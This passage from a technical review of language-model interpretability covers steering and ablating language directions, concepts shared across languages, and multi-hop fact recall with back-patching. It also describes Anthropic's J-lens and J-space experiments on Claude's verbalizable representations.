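In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding this direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from almost none to 99.4%. A random vector of the same length raised it to only 2.7%. Steering from Chinese to English cut the share from 89.0% to 0.3%.

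Ablating the direction at a single early or middle layer left the share of Chinese close to 89%, but ablating it at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%. The model therefore depends on this direction just before the output, but can usually still write Chinese if it loses the direction earlier. Srivastav concludes that the direction is part of a broader representation of language. Later layers might also restore the language, so a stricter test would erase the whole difference between the two languages' average activations at every layer.

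The best layers to steer depended on the languages. In the same model, steering from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23, while steering from English to Spanish also worked around layers 5 to 7. Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in every model compared. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of attempts towards English succeeded without producing heavily repetitive text, compared with 6.6% of attempts towards Chinese. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier.

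Moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese on 98% of 200 science questions. Its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%, mostly because some replies lacked a valid final answer. Of the 174 replies with a valid final answer, 92.5% were correct, so the model's knowledge remained largely usable in Chinese.

### Concepts shared across languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether models represent a concept separately from its language. They took activations from one translation prompt, such as "book" from German to Italian, and patched them into another, such as "lemon" from French to Chinese. When they patched the last token in Llama 2 7B, the result depended on the layer:

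| Layers patched | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The output language is therefore in place before the concept arrives, and a researcher can change the language while keeping the concept. But the model might hold a separate version of "book" for each input language and translate between them. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over prompts in five input languages. If each activation is a shared concept part plus a language part, averaging keeps the concept part and blurs the language part. Averaging should blur the concept too if each language has its own version of it.

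The right Chinese word was more likely after patching in the average activation across languages than after patching in a single language's activation. Five other models showed the same improvement. This is good evidence that languages share part of a concept's representation, though only for single words in prompts that explicitly ask for a translation.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found similar sharing for grammar. They trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B and found features for number, gender and tense that many languages shared. Ablating only these features reduced classifiers' accuracy to near chance across languages, and changing them altered the models' translations. This is compatible with the BERT result, since a model can encode nouns and verbs differently while sharing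 each encoding across languages.

Transfer between languages is often incomplete. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) reports that directions from other languages raised the average success rate from 12.1% to 20.4%, with weaker results for Bengali than for German. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) applied probes trained in each of 17 languages to the others and found that accuracy fell as the languages' grammars became less alike (correlation −0.66). Four of the probes did no better than chance even in their own language. Excluding them weakened the correlation to −0.47, so they accounted for some of the apparent difference between languages.

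According to *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), directions derived from English for choosing a tool also switched the model's choice of tool in Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish. But vectors for different tools were also similar across languages, so a high cosine similarity did not show that two vectors represented the same tool.

### Separating the shared part from the rest

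Most of these results can be explained if an activation combines a shared concept with details of the setting. Comparing whole vectors can then make one concept look like several, because the details may account for most of the vector. Averaging over languages, or choosing attention heads for their stability, brings out the shared part. Both parts can affect the output. For example, the relation "antonym" determines the answer, and the format determines whether the model writes it as a word or a letter. The reversal curse seems to be a different problem, in which the model never connects two representations of the same person.

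Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, built this idea into a probe. It scores an activation h from setting z as

score = w₀·h + w_z·h + b

Here w₀ is a direction shared by all settings, w_z is a direction specific to one setting and perpendicular to w₀, and b is a constant. Training fits both directions together. The researchers then made the setting a misleading cue. For grammatical number, 95% of singular subjects in the training data were in simple phrases, and 95% of plural subjects were in phrases with a relative clause. The test data reversed these proportions, so a probe that had learned sentence structure instead of number would be right about 5% of the time. For refusal, the two settings were direct and disguised requests.

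The table shows results on the reversed data. The first number in each cell is reading accuracy. The second measures steering by dividing the probability of the original continuation by that of the opposite one. Lower is better, and a value below 1 means that steering made the opposite continuation the more likely one.

| Task and model | Ordinary probe | Difference in means | Shared direction | Shared plus setting-specific |
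|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2, layer 11 | 31.3%, 25.1 | 6.0%, 0.18 | 82.6%, 9.25 | 84.1%, 1.05 |
| Number, Gemma 2B | 9.2%, 9.18 | 6.0%, 10.3 | 68.5%, 2.71 | 12.8%, 1.13 |
| Number, Ministral 3B | 7.2%, 57.9 | 6.0%, 0.27 | 79.4%, 0.17 | 6.1%, 0.48 |
| Refusal, Gemma 2B | 46.5%, 0.81 | 44.0%, 0.044 | 81.5%, 0.010 | 43.4%, 0.006 |

The shared direction was much more reliable for reading than an ordinary probe. Adding the setting-specific direction improved steering in three of these four cases but made reading far less accurate in three. In GPT-2, the difference in means was the best direction for steering, even though using it to read grammatical number gave the correct answer only 6% of the time. This direction probably contained both number and sentence structure, with structure dominating the reading and number affecting the verb.

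A setting-specific direction may not be a separate representation of the concept. In Ministral, the combined probe scored 6.1%, about what sentence structure alone would give. Because one label made up 95% of the training examples in each setting, the extra direction probably reflected which label was common there.

As a check, Karlekar and colleagues propose giving each example the direction from another setting and measuring how much accuracy falls. They tried this on GPT-2 activations to which they had added artificial concepts of known structure. Accuracy barely fell when the concept was entirely shared, fell a little when each setting added some information of its own, and fell a great deal when the settings represented the concept in conflicting ways.

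## Representations that form too late or at the wrong token

Where a representation forms can determine whether a model uses it. At each layer and token position, a transformer can use only what earlier layers wrote at that position and the positions before it. In "Paris was rainy. Which country is it in?", no activation at "Paris" can depend on the question, because the question comes later. Similarly, if layer 20 computes something that only layer 10 could have used, the result may be correct and decodable but too late for the model to use.

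A model can get around this by writing out intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, so the written results are available to every layer.

### Two facts in one pass

Researchers study this constraint with questions that need two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first identify the performer, John Lennon (the bridge entity), and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Suppose only layers 3 to 6 of a ten-layer model can recall facts, and the model has formed a representation of Lennon at the word "Imagine" by the end of layer r. An attention head in layer r + 1 can copy this representation to the last token, where the multilayer perceptron in the same layer can use it to recall Yoko Ono. The model can therefore answer if r is at most 5. If r is 6, the representation reaches the last token at layer 7 and may be decodable there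 from that layer on, but no remaining layer can recall Lennon's spouse.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this failure in six Llama and Pythia models. They built 82,020 two-fact questions and, for each model, removed those it could answer with part of the question missing. To see which entity an activation represented, they copied the activation into another prompt that led the model to name and describe the entity. The bridge tended to appear at "Imagine" in early layers, and the final answer at the last token in later layers. They found signs of information passing between the two positions in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

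They then took questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. They saved an activation from one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. This method, called back-patching, lets the model use its earlier layers to process a result that formed in a later one.

| Model | Layers | Bridge appears at "Imagine", right answers | Bridge appears at "Imagine", wrong answers | Failures repaired at "Imagine" | Failures repaired at last token |
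|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The repair rates are less impressive than they look. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs. Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which might help even if no representation had formed too late. At "Imagine", it worked best with activations from low layers, where the model was still computing the bridge, so it may often have helped the model retrieve the first fact and not the second. The timing evidence is mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in failures than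 in successes, but by three layers at most, and it appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

### Too late, or in the wrong form

Small models trained from scratch show more clearly why later layers may be unable to recall the second fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of them in two-fact questions. The model could answer new combinations if the second fact had appeared in the two-fact training questions, and it consistently failed if it had not.

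The model represented the bridge entity by layer 5 even when it failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the upper layers never learning to look up a fact from a bridge entity. When the model sees a single fact, its lower layers already produce the answer, so its upper layers only have to turn that answer into an output. In support of this, a linear formula predicted the final activation from the layer-5 activation almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-fact questions. The failures largely disappeared when the researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the same layers processed the input twice.

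Lateness may not fully explain the failure. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a test that put the bridge activation where the bridge entity's own token would normally be. The model still could not recall the second fact if it had never used that fact in a two-fact question. The lower layers had apparently learned to recognise the entity from its input token, and the bridge activation represented it in a different form. Training the model to repeat each entity's name after seeing it made the two forms more similar and restored two-fact reasoning.

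Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found problems with both the timing and the form of representations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by a person's name, Shi replaced the activation at the last token with the model's own activation for the right country. This helped Qwen2.5-7B recall a fact about the country when done in layers 2 to 10, but not in late layers.

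Shi also trained the models on new facts, for example that a person had become a citizen of Japan. The models could state 97% to 100% of these facts, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that required combining a new fact with another, such as naming the head of state of that person's country. They answered 51% to 54% of the equivalent questions about their original facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the layer 24 (of 28) activation at the end of the phrase referring to the country was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of questions. Training had taught the model to state the new country without reliably making the phrase represent it in the layers that recall facts about countries.

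Replacing that activation with the model's own representation of the new country raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B from between 21% and 28%, depending on how Shi had taught the fact, to about 55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Shi then added a term to the training objective that penalised the difference between the two representations:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the activation at the end of the country phrase, and e is the original model's activation when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. On the questions where accuracy had been about 30%, adding this term raised it to 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. Putting the old country back into models trained this way lowered their accuracy again, which is good evidence that they use this representation.

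### Do models recall facts in order?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that, in longer chains, the answer can become decodable before the bridge, contrary to the order assumed so far. In Llama 3 8B, on questions that needed four facts, the final answer was first decodable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge was first decodable at the subject's token at layer 5.6. They found no reversal for two-fact questions. They suggest that early layers recall many associated facts at once and that later attention picks out the answer. On this view, back-patching works by strengthening the early recall of useful facts.

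An early answer may be only a guess from the wording of the question. Liu and colleagues required the model to know every fact in the chain, but unlike Biran and colleagues, they don't describe removing questions the model could answer from part of the wording. The early signal may also have little effect. In GPT-J, disrupting the last tokens in early layers had a larger effect than disrupting the subject, but in Llama 3 it had a much smaller one.

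There is better evidence that models can fit only a few steps into one forward pass. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) asked models to find paths through graphs without writing out any steps. Tiny transformers learned to plan three steps ahead, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five, and GPT-5.4 managed seven when given examples. A strategy learned on at most five steps also worked for eight, so part of the limit was in discovering the strategy rather than carrying it out. Ordinary training may be slow to teach even two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens had barely learned to combine two facts without writing out steps.

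### Images that become readable late

Models that accept images face a similar problem, because they must recognise what is in a picture before recalling facts about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested how well 14 such models recalled facts about things they had correctly identified in pictures. Eleven recalled fewer facts than the matching language model did when given the name in text. In three LLaVA models, which connect an image encoder to an existing language model, probes could not reliably identify the pictured object until the middle or late layers. In two models with little or no loss of recall, probes worked well at every layer.

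The researchers copied the outputs of early multilayer perceptrons from the text-only models into the LLaVA models. This repaired 35% of failures, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. Back-patching, which moves the late image representation to an earlier layer, was not enough and repaired only 13%. Asking the models to reason in writing helped most of them. Pixtral-12B's accuracy rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above the 45% that its text-only counterpart reached with the same prompt.

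Back-patching did better in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), where Nikankin, Arad and colleagues studied five tasks. They found that image activations came to resemble those for equivalent text only after information had passed from them to later tokens. Moving the late activations back to earlier layers raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, about a third of the gap between images and text. The same treatment usually helped text prompts less, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But for factual recall the gain was at most 2.4 points, which fits the weak result in the LLaVA models.

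### Concepts that a model holds without expressing

A concept's representation can also form early enough to affect the output but fade before affecting it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens matched a direction for that word. The match was stronger than when the models were told not to think about the word, and the difference usually emerged in the second half of the network. In Claude Opus 4.1 the match fell to baseline by the last layer, while in all the Claude 3 models it stayed above baseline.

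Lindsey calls the persistent pattern a "motor impulse", as if the model were close to outputting the word, and the fading pattern "silent". Since the next word depends on the last layer's activation, fading by that layer is a good reason to expect little effect on the output. But the measurement covers only one direction per word, so it could miss another form in which the last layer might represent the word.

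In 2026, researchers repeated the experiment on 14 open-weight models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. This representation faded most clearly in the two largest Qwen3 models and persisted in every version of Tulu 3. Whether it faded also depended on the word. In Qwen3-14B, "mirrors" faded but "denim" persisted. Even when the representation persisted, the Qwen and Gemma models still gave a high probability to copying the sentence correctly. A concept can therefore be present in the last layer but too weak to change the output word.

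Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a silent concept can matter later, depending on its layer and position. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually replied that it was an accident. It accepted the word as intended more often if Lindsey had added the "bread" direction before the forced answer, but not if the direction came only afterwards. This worked best just over halfway through the network. It did not work about two-thirds of the way through, although that was the best layer for getting the model to report an added concept. The two behaviours seem to depend on the concept at different layers. The J-space, a set of reportable representations introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also lies within a band of intermediate layers, according to Dehaene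 and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

### Finding the layers where a concept matters

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and intervene where it is most accurate. But a probe's accuracy shows where information has accumulated, and the components that use that information may have already read it at an earlier layer. In the extreme case, the last layer's output at a token affects only the prediction of the next token. A probe could decode a concept perfectly from that output, even though the model can't use that copy when it processes later tokens.

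*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with patching in an image model trained to count black shapes. The model gives its answer from a summary token called CLS, which gathers information from the image.

| Activation | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | Low | Can change the count |
| Shape, final layers | Above 90% | None |
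| CLS, middle layers | About 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | High | Changes the count |

In the middle layers, the CLS token already contained a good estimate of the count, but later attention probably kept updating it from the shape tokens, which would undo the patch to CLS. By the final layers, CLS already had the information from the shape tokens, and they no longer affected the count. In the middle layers, the shape tokens carried only a rough signal of the count. Patching one shape's activations from a three-shape image into an image of that shape alone raised the count from one to two, but never to three.

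Probes can also be about equally accurate at every layer. In two models studied in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer, but changing a single direction at a chosen layer had a clear effect in one model and no significant effect in the other. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found almost no correlation in the speech-recognition model Whisper between how well a layer's probe identified a speaker's gender and how much steering at that layer helped. The probe worked best at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. The two measures did agree for speakers' ages in another speech model, HuBERT, so a probe can sometimes narrow the search for a layer to steer.

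Patching the whole activation at one layer after another is a better way to find where a concept affects behaviour. In the two-fact question, patching "Imagine" should change the answer in early layers, but not after the needed information has reached the last token. Patching the last token should start to change the answer at about the same layer. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), steering along a probe's direction changed nothing at any strength tried, but patching whole activations revealed an effect confined to certain layers.

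A successful patch at layer 3 does not mean that layer 4 uses the concept, because the residual stream carries the change to every later layer. The highest layer where patching still works is more informative, since something above it must use the concept. Researchers can check this by blocking attention to the token from a given layer upward. When Shi did this in Qwen2.5-7B, the model kept at least 90% of its correct answers only if the block began at layer 24 or later, although inserting the right country had stopped helping at a much earlier layer. Later layers still use the bridge, but some of the computation that depends on it has already happened by then. Blocking attention in a few layers at a time can show where that computation begins; Biran and colleagues blocked seven at a time. These tests share the general pitfalls of patching, such as backup copies of the concept at other positions.

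## Representations used for report and reasoning but not for routine text

A language model that has read a Spanish passage can continue it in Spanish and can also say which language it is in. If both behaviours depend on one representation of the language, changing that representation should change both. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic changed a representation of the passage's language in Claude. The model then said that the passage was in French but continued writing in Spanish, which suggests that the two behaviours depend on different representations of the language.

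### The J-lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues were looking for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the J-lens, takes its name from the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of slopes like the one that Shafran and Geva used. Each slope gives the effect of a small change to one layer's activation on the last layer's, and the J-lens averages these slopes over 1,000 prompts:

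J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at position t in the layer under study, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at t′, the same or a later position. The average covers all such pairs in all the prompts. Each layer has its own J.

To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J, rescale the result as the model itself does before producing output, and apply the model's output weights, W:

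J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of the tokens that this activation would, in an average context, make the model more likely to say now or later. Each row of the product WJ is one token's J-lens vector, a direction in activation space at that layer.

The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J and treats a middle layer's activation as if it were already in the form the last layer uses. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares it with the J-lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

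A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so one could build almost any activation from enough J-lens vectors. The J-space therefore includes only activations that are weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. A fitting procedure finds a close match to each activation within the J-space. This match is the activation's J-space part, and the rest is the remainder. The J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

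### Changing an unspoken step

To test whether Claude uses these vectors, the researchers swapped one concept for another. They worked out how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contained and exchanged the two amounts:

h′ = h + (b − a)v + (a − b)u

Here v and u are the J-lens vectors for the two concepts, and a and b are the amounts of each. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", then after the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The two vectors may overlap, so the method solves for both amounts together. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

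Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8". When the researchers replaced its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered "6". Neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

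An arithmetic example shows that the model uses the swapped value in later steps. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it has to find 21 and then 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

One J-lens vector can also serve several tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 tasks about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active. The model may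 compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

### Splitting a concept into two parts

These swaps show that J-lens vectors affect answers, but other directions that represent the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the J-lens and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder.

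In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To get a concept vector for each item, the researchers took the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about that item and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

In the other experiment, the model answered 90 two-step questions. Here the vector for an unspoken concept was the model's average activation over prompts that hinted at the concept in different ways and asked different questions about it, minus the average for all the concepts. The J-space part of the vector typically held 10–15% of the variance.

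The researchers then swapped concepts using only one part at a time. They also repeated the swaps of the remainder while clamping the concept's J-space coordinates (holding them at their values from an undisturbed run) so that later layers could not write the new concept back into the J-space.

| What is swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five likeliest answers | Two-step question: new answer is the likeliest |
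|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The gap between 59% and 5% in the naming experiment may understate the remainder's natural influence, because the researchers gave every change the same length. In the original concept vectors, the remainder is almost four times as long as the J-space part. A related experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers added one part of a concept vector while the model read a question about whether it could detect an implanted thought. Adding the remainder rarely led the model to name the concept, even at several times the strength that worked for the J-space part.

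Clamping was also almost certain to reduce the naming result to zero. In the last few layers, the J-lens vector for "rugby" is nearly the same as the output weights for "rugby", so holding that coordinate fixed at every layer comes close to preventing the model from saying the word. The two-step experiment is a better test because the clamped concept and the measured answer are different words, such as a country and its capital.

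The fall from 28% to 6% in that experiment suggests that the remainder affects the answer mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. The two parts would then be successive stages, like BERT's encodings of number at the noun and the verb, rather than independent copies that can each produce the answer.

### Naming a language and writing in it

The split experiments measured only reports and reasoning. To find out whether other behaviours depend on the same vectors, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was clear from the text but never stated. They then swapped the J-lens vector for that language with another one while the model processed a question about the passage. One passage was in Spanish:

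| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway, when a French sentence has been inserted | Yes | Yes |

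Across the eight passages, the swap changed the named language and the answers inferred from it on essentially every trial. It had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting the foreign sentence. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in every task, so there was something to swap in each.

The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the passage's activations were unchanged and the model could attend to them while writing. The experiment shows that the model relies on the J-space at the question to name the language but not to continue the passage. Continuing the passage might still depend on the J-space at the passage's tokens. Repeating the swap there, and on each new word as the model writes, would test this. The sample is also small. Even if a swap changed none of eight continuations, the true rate of change could plausibly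 be as high as 31%.

In a second experiment, the researchers swapped J-lens vectors at every position. A model that continues text with a fixed line width must track how many characters are in the current line. The researchers gave the model 11 such passages and asked it to continue the text, to state the number of characters in a line, or to give the first letter of that number. In one example, they exchanged the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The stated count changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter changed from "F" to "S", but the line breaks did not move.

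The unchanged line breaks are not surprising. Numbers were almost absent from the J-lens readings while the model continued the text, so the swap had little or nothing to exchange. This absence is more informative than the failed swap, because the model still broke its lines at about the right width and so must have tracked their length in some form. The J-lens could detect the same counts when the model needed them to answer a question. The count apparently exists in another form during routine writing, and the model produces a J-space version when it needs to state the number or reason about it.

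Grammatical tense followed the same pattern. When the researchers asked the model to predict the next word of a passage, it chose a word in the past tense, but "past" did not appear in the J-lens readings. "Past" did appear while the model read the same passage if the task was to say when the events took place.

### Can the two forms vary separately?

*J-Space* describes the language result as evidence of at least two components or routes for using one fact. This leaves open whether a single representation feeds two routes or each route has its own. Showing that there are two representations requires evidence that one can change without the other.

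Gurnee and colleagues showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. At the code's tokens, they measured the activation along the J-lens vectors for words such as "python". They also took a reading there from a difference-in-means probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each.

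The instruction typically raised the J-lens reading by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Real examples of the property raised the probe by three to six standard deviations, though some had little effect on the J-lens reading. For example, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking.

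So ordinary text can change either reading while leaving the other nearly the same, without any editing of the activations. The two readings may track different concepts, as the harmfulness and refusal directions do, with one tracking what the text is and the other what the model has been told to think about. This explanation fits the character counts less well, because there the model used the same quantity for breaking lines and for answering questions.

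A further test would be to change the representation outside the J-space and look for the opposite pattern. If a direction like Srivastav's made Claude continue a Spanish passage in French but still call the passage Spanish, this would show that neither behaviour is simply harder to disrupt than the other.

A model might keep both forms because they suit different uses. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that when many parts of a network produce a concept and many others use it, they all need to use the same direction for it. He compares this to a standard interface between pieces of software. If only one part of the network uses a concept, and always gets it from the same source, the two can use a form that the rest of the network doesn't share. A character count used only to place line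 breaks would be a good candidate for such a form.

### The layers involved

Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens gives meaningful readings only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers the readings are mostly noise, and in later ones they turn into predictions of the next word. Several statistics mark the same boundaries, but the researchers calculated all of them from J-lens vectors, so the early readings might be noisy because the lens fails there rather than because concepts are absent.

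One experiment located the lower boundary without the lens. In sentences such as one about wanting to visit a country, the researchers replaced the country's name with a blend of two countries' starting vectors. In the early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them, so the model's processing seems to change at that depth.

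Within the band, two behaviours can depend on a concept at different layers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, suggested a test based on experiments with people. The model read a sentence that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip to France. It then had to name either the country or a different one. The researchers ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept in early or late layers of the band:

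| Layers ablated | Asked to name the implied concept | Asked to name something else |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54% | Hardly affected | Wrongly names the implied concept about five times as often |
| 75–92% | Less likely to name it | Even less likely to name it |

The late vector therefore seems to promote saying the word, while the early one helps the model avoid it. Ablating the early vector of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The model may still be able to name the implied concept because later layers recompute it, as in other cases of self-repair. Someone who tested only naming would have concluded that the early vector has no role, even though another behaviour depends on it.

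### Removing most of the J-space at once

To test more generally which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the 10 most active J-lens vectors at each position. They did not ablate vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply block the model's likely next output. Ablating across the most layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero. On ordinary documents, the ablation usually changed the model's next-word predictions much less.

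The researchers also tested how ablation affected 14 tasks. Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a passage, picking the odd one out, or judging a sentence's sentiment or grammar. But it reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance to well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 on two-step questions, trivia questions, analogies, summarising, translating, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

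They interpret this as a division between shallow processing and flexible reasoning, but the impaired tasks also require the model to come up with its own words, while the unaffected ones have answers that are already in the prompt or come from a short list. Ablation impaired performance on trivia questions, which may need only one step of recall, but not on multiple-choice exam questions. Since J-lens vectors are directions that promote words, ablating them could make it harder for the model to find the right word even if its reasoning is intact. Protecting the ten most likely next tokens doesn't rule this out, because the ablation can still remove a word that the model is preparing for later in its answer.

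Arithmetic word problems provide some evidence for the researchers' interpretation. The ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered the same problems directly. The model has to produce the answer in both cases, so trouble finding words cannot easily explain the difference. Written steps would help if the ablation mainly stops the model from holding intermediate results in its activations.

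### What the definition builds in

The J-lens selects directions by how much they affect words, so it is unsurprising that the J-space part of a concept vector controls what the model reports and the remainder does not. Shafran and Geva found that few dimensions have much effect on the output in any given context. If so, most of the variance in almost any concept vector will have little effect, whether or not the model has a special set of reportable representations. A stronger test would compare the J-space part with another small part of the concept vector, chosen for its general influence on later layers rather than its effect on words.

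The definition explains less of the evidence on reasoning. It does not predict that replacing "spider" with "ant" would turn "8" into "6", or that the effect of the number 63 would depend on which step it replaced. The averaging also does not depend on the task, so it could not have favoured naming a language over writing in it. These results depend on how the model uses the vectors in particular cases.

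An appendix to the same study describes a check that does not use the J-lens. In the arithmetic problem, Opus 4.5's J-lens readings showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The researchers then changed each value by adding a difference in means at one layer at a time. Changing 21 affected the answer at around 71% of the way through the network, changing 42 at around 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens showed each number at the same depth.

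Another limitation is that each J-lens vector stands for one token, so a concept such as photosynthesis, which takes several tokens to write, has no vector of its own. Gurnee and colleagues tested two-step questions whose unspoken concept was one to four tokens long, and found that reading and swapping concepts both worked much less well for the longer ones. They then built a replacement vector for each word from the noise-corrected average activation on passages that stop just before the word would appear. These vectors worked about equally well at every length. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which no J-lens vector for part of a name could do.

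A concept may be missing from the J-space only because it lacks a single-token name. This could account for some of the failed swaps, but not for the missing character counts, since the lens could detect those numbers when the task required them. Nanda adds that a J-lens vector is only a noisy estimate of the direction the model uses. This noise harms interventions more than readings, because ablating the vector removes only part of the concept, and pushing strongly along it also pushes along the error.

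### A partial replication

Claude's weights are not public, so researchers outside Anthropic have to repeat these experiments on other models. Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts. The results were mixed:

- Swapping concepts changed what the model reported, but only weakly.
- Telling the model what to think about changed the J-lens readings moderately.
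- The layers fell into bands, though there were more of them than in Claude and the boundaries were less clear.
- Tests with concepts in different languages worked, for both readings and swaps.
- On two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken concept had some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better.
- The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed.

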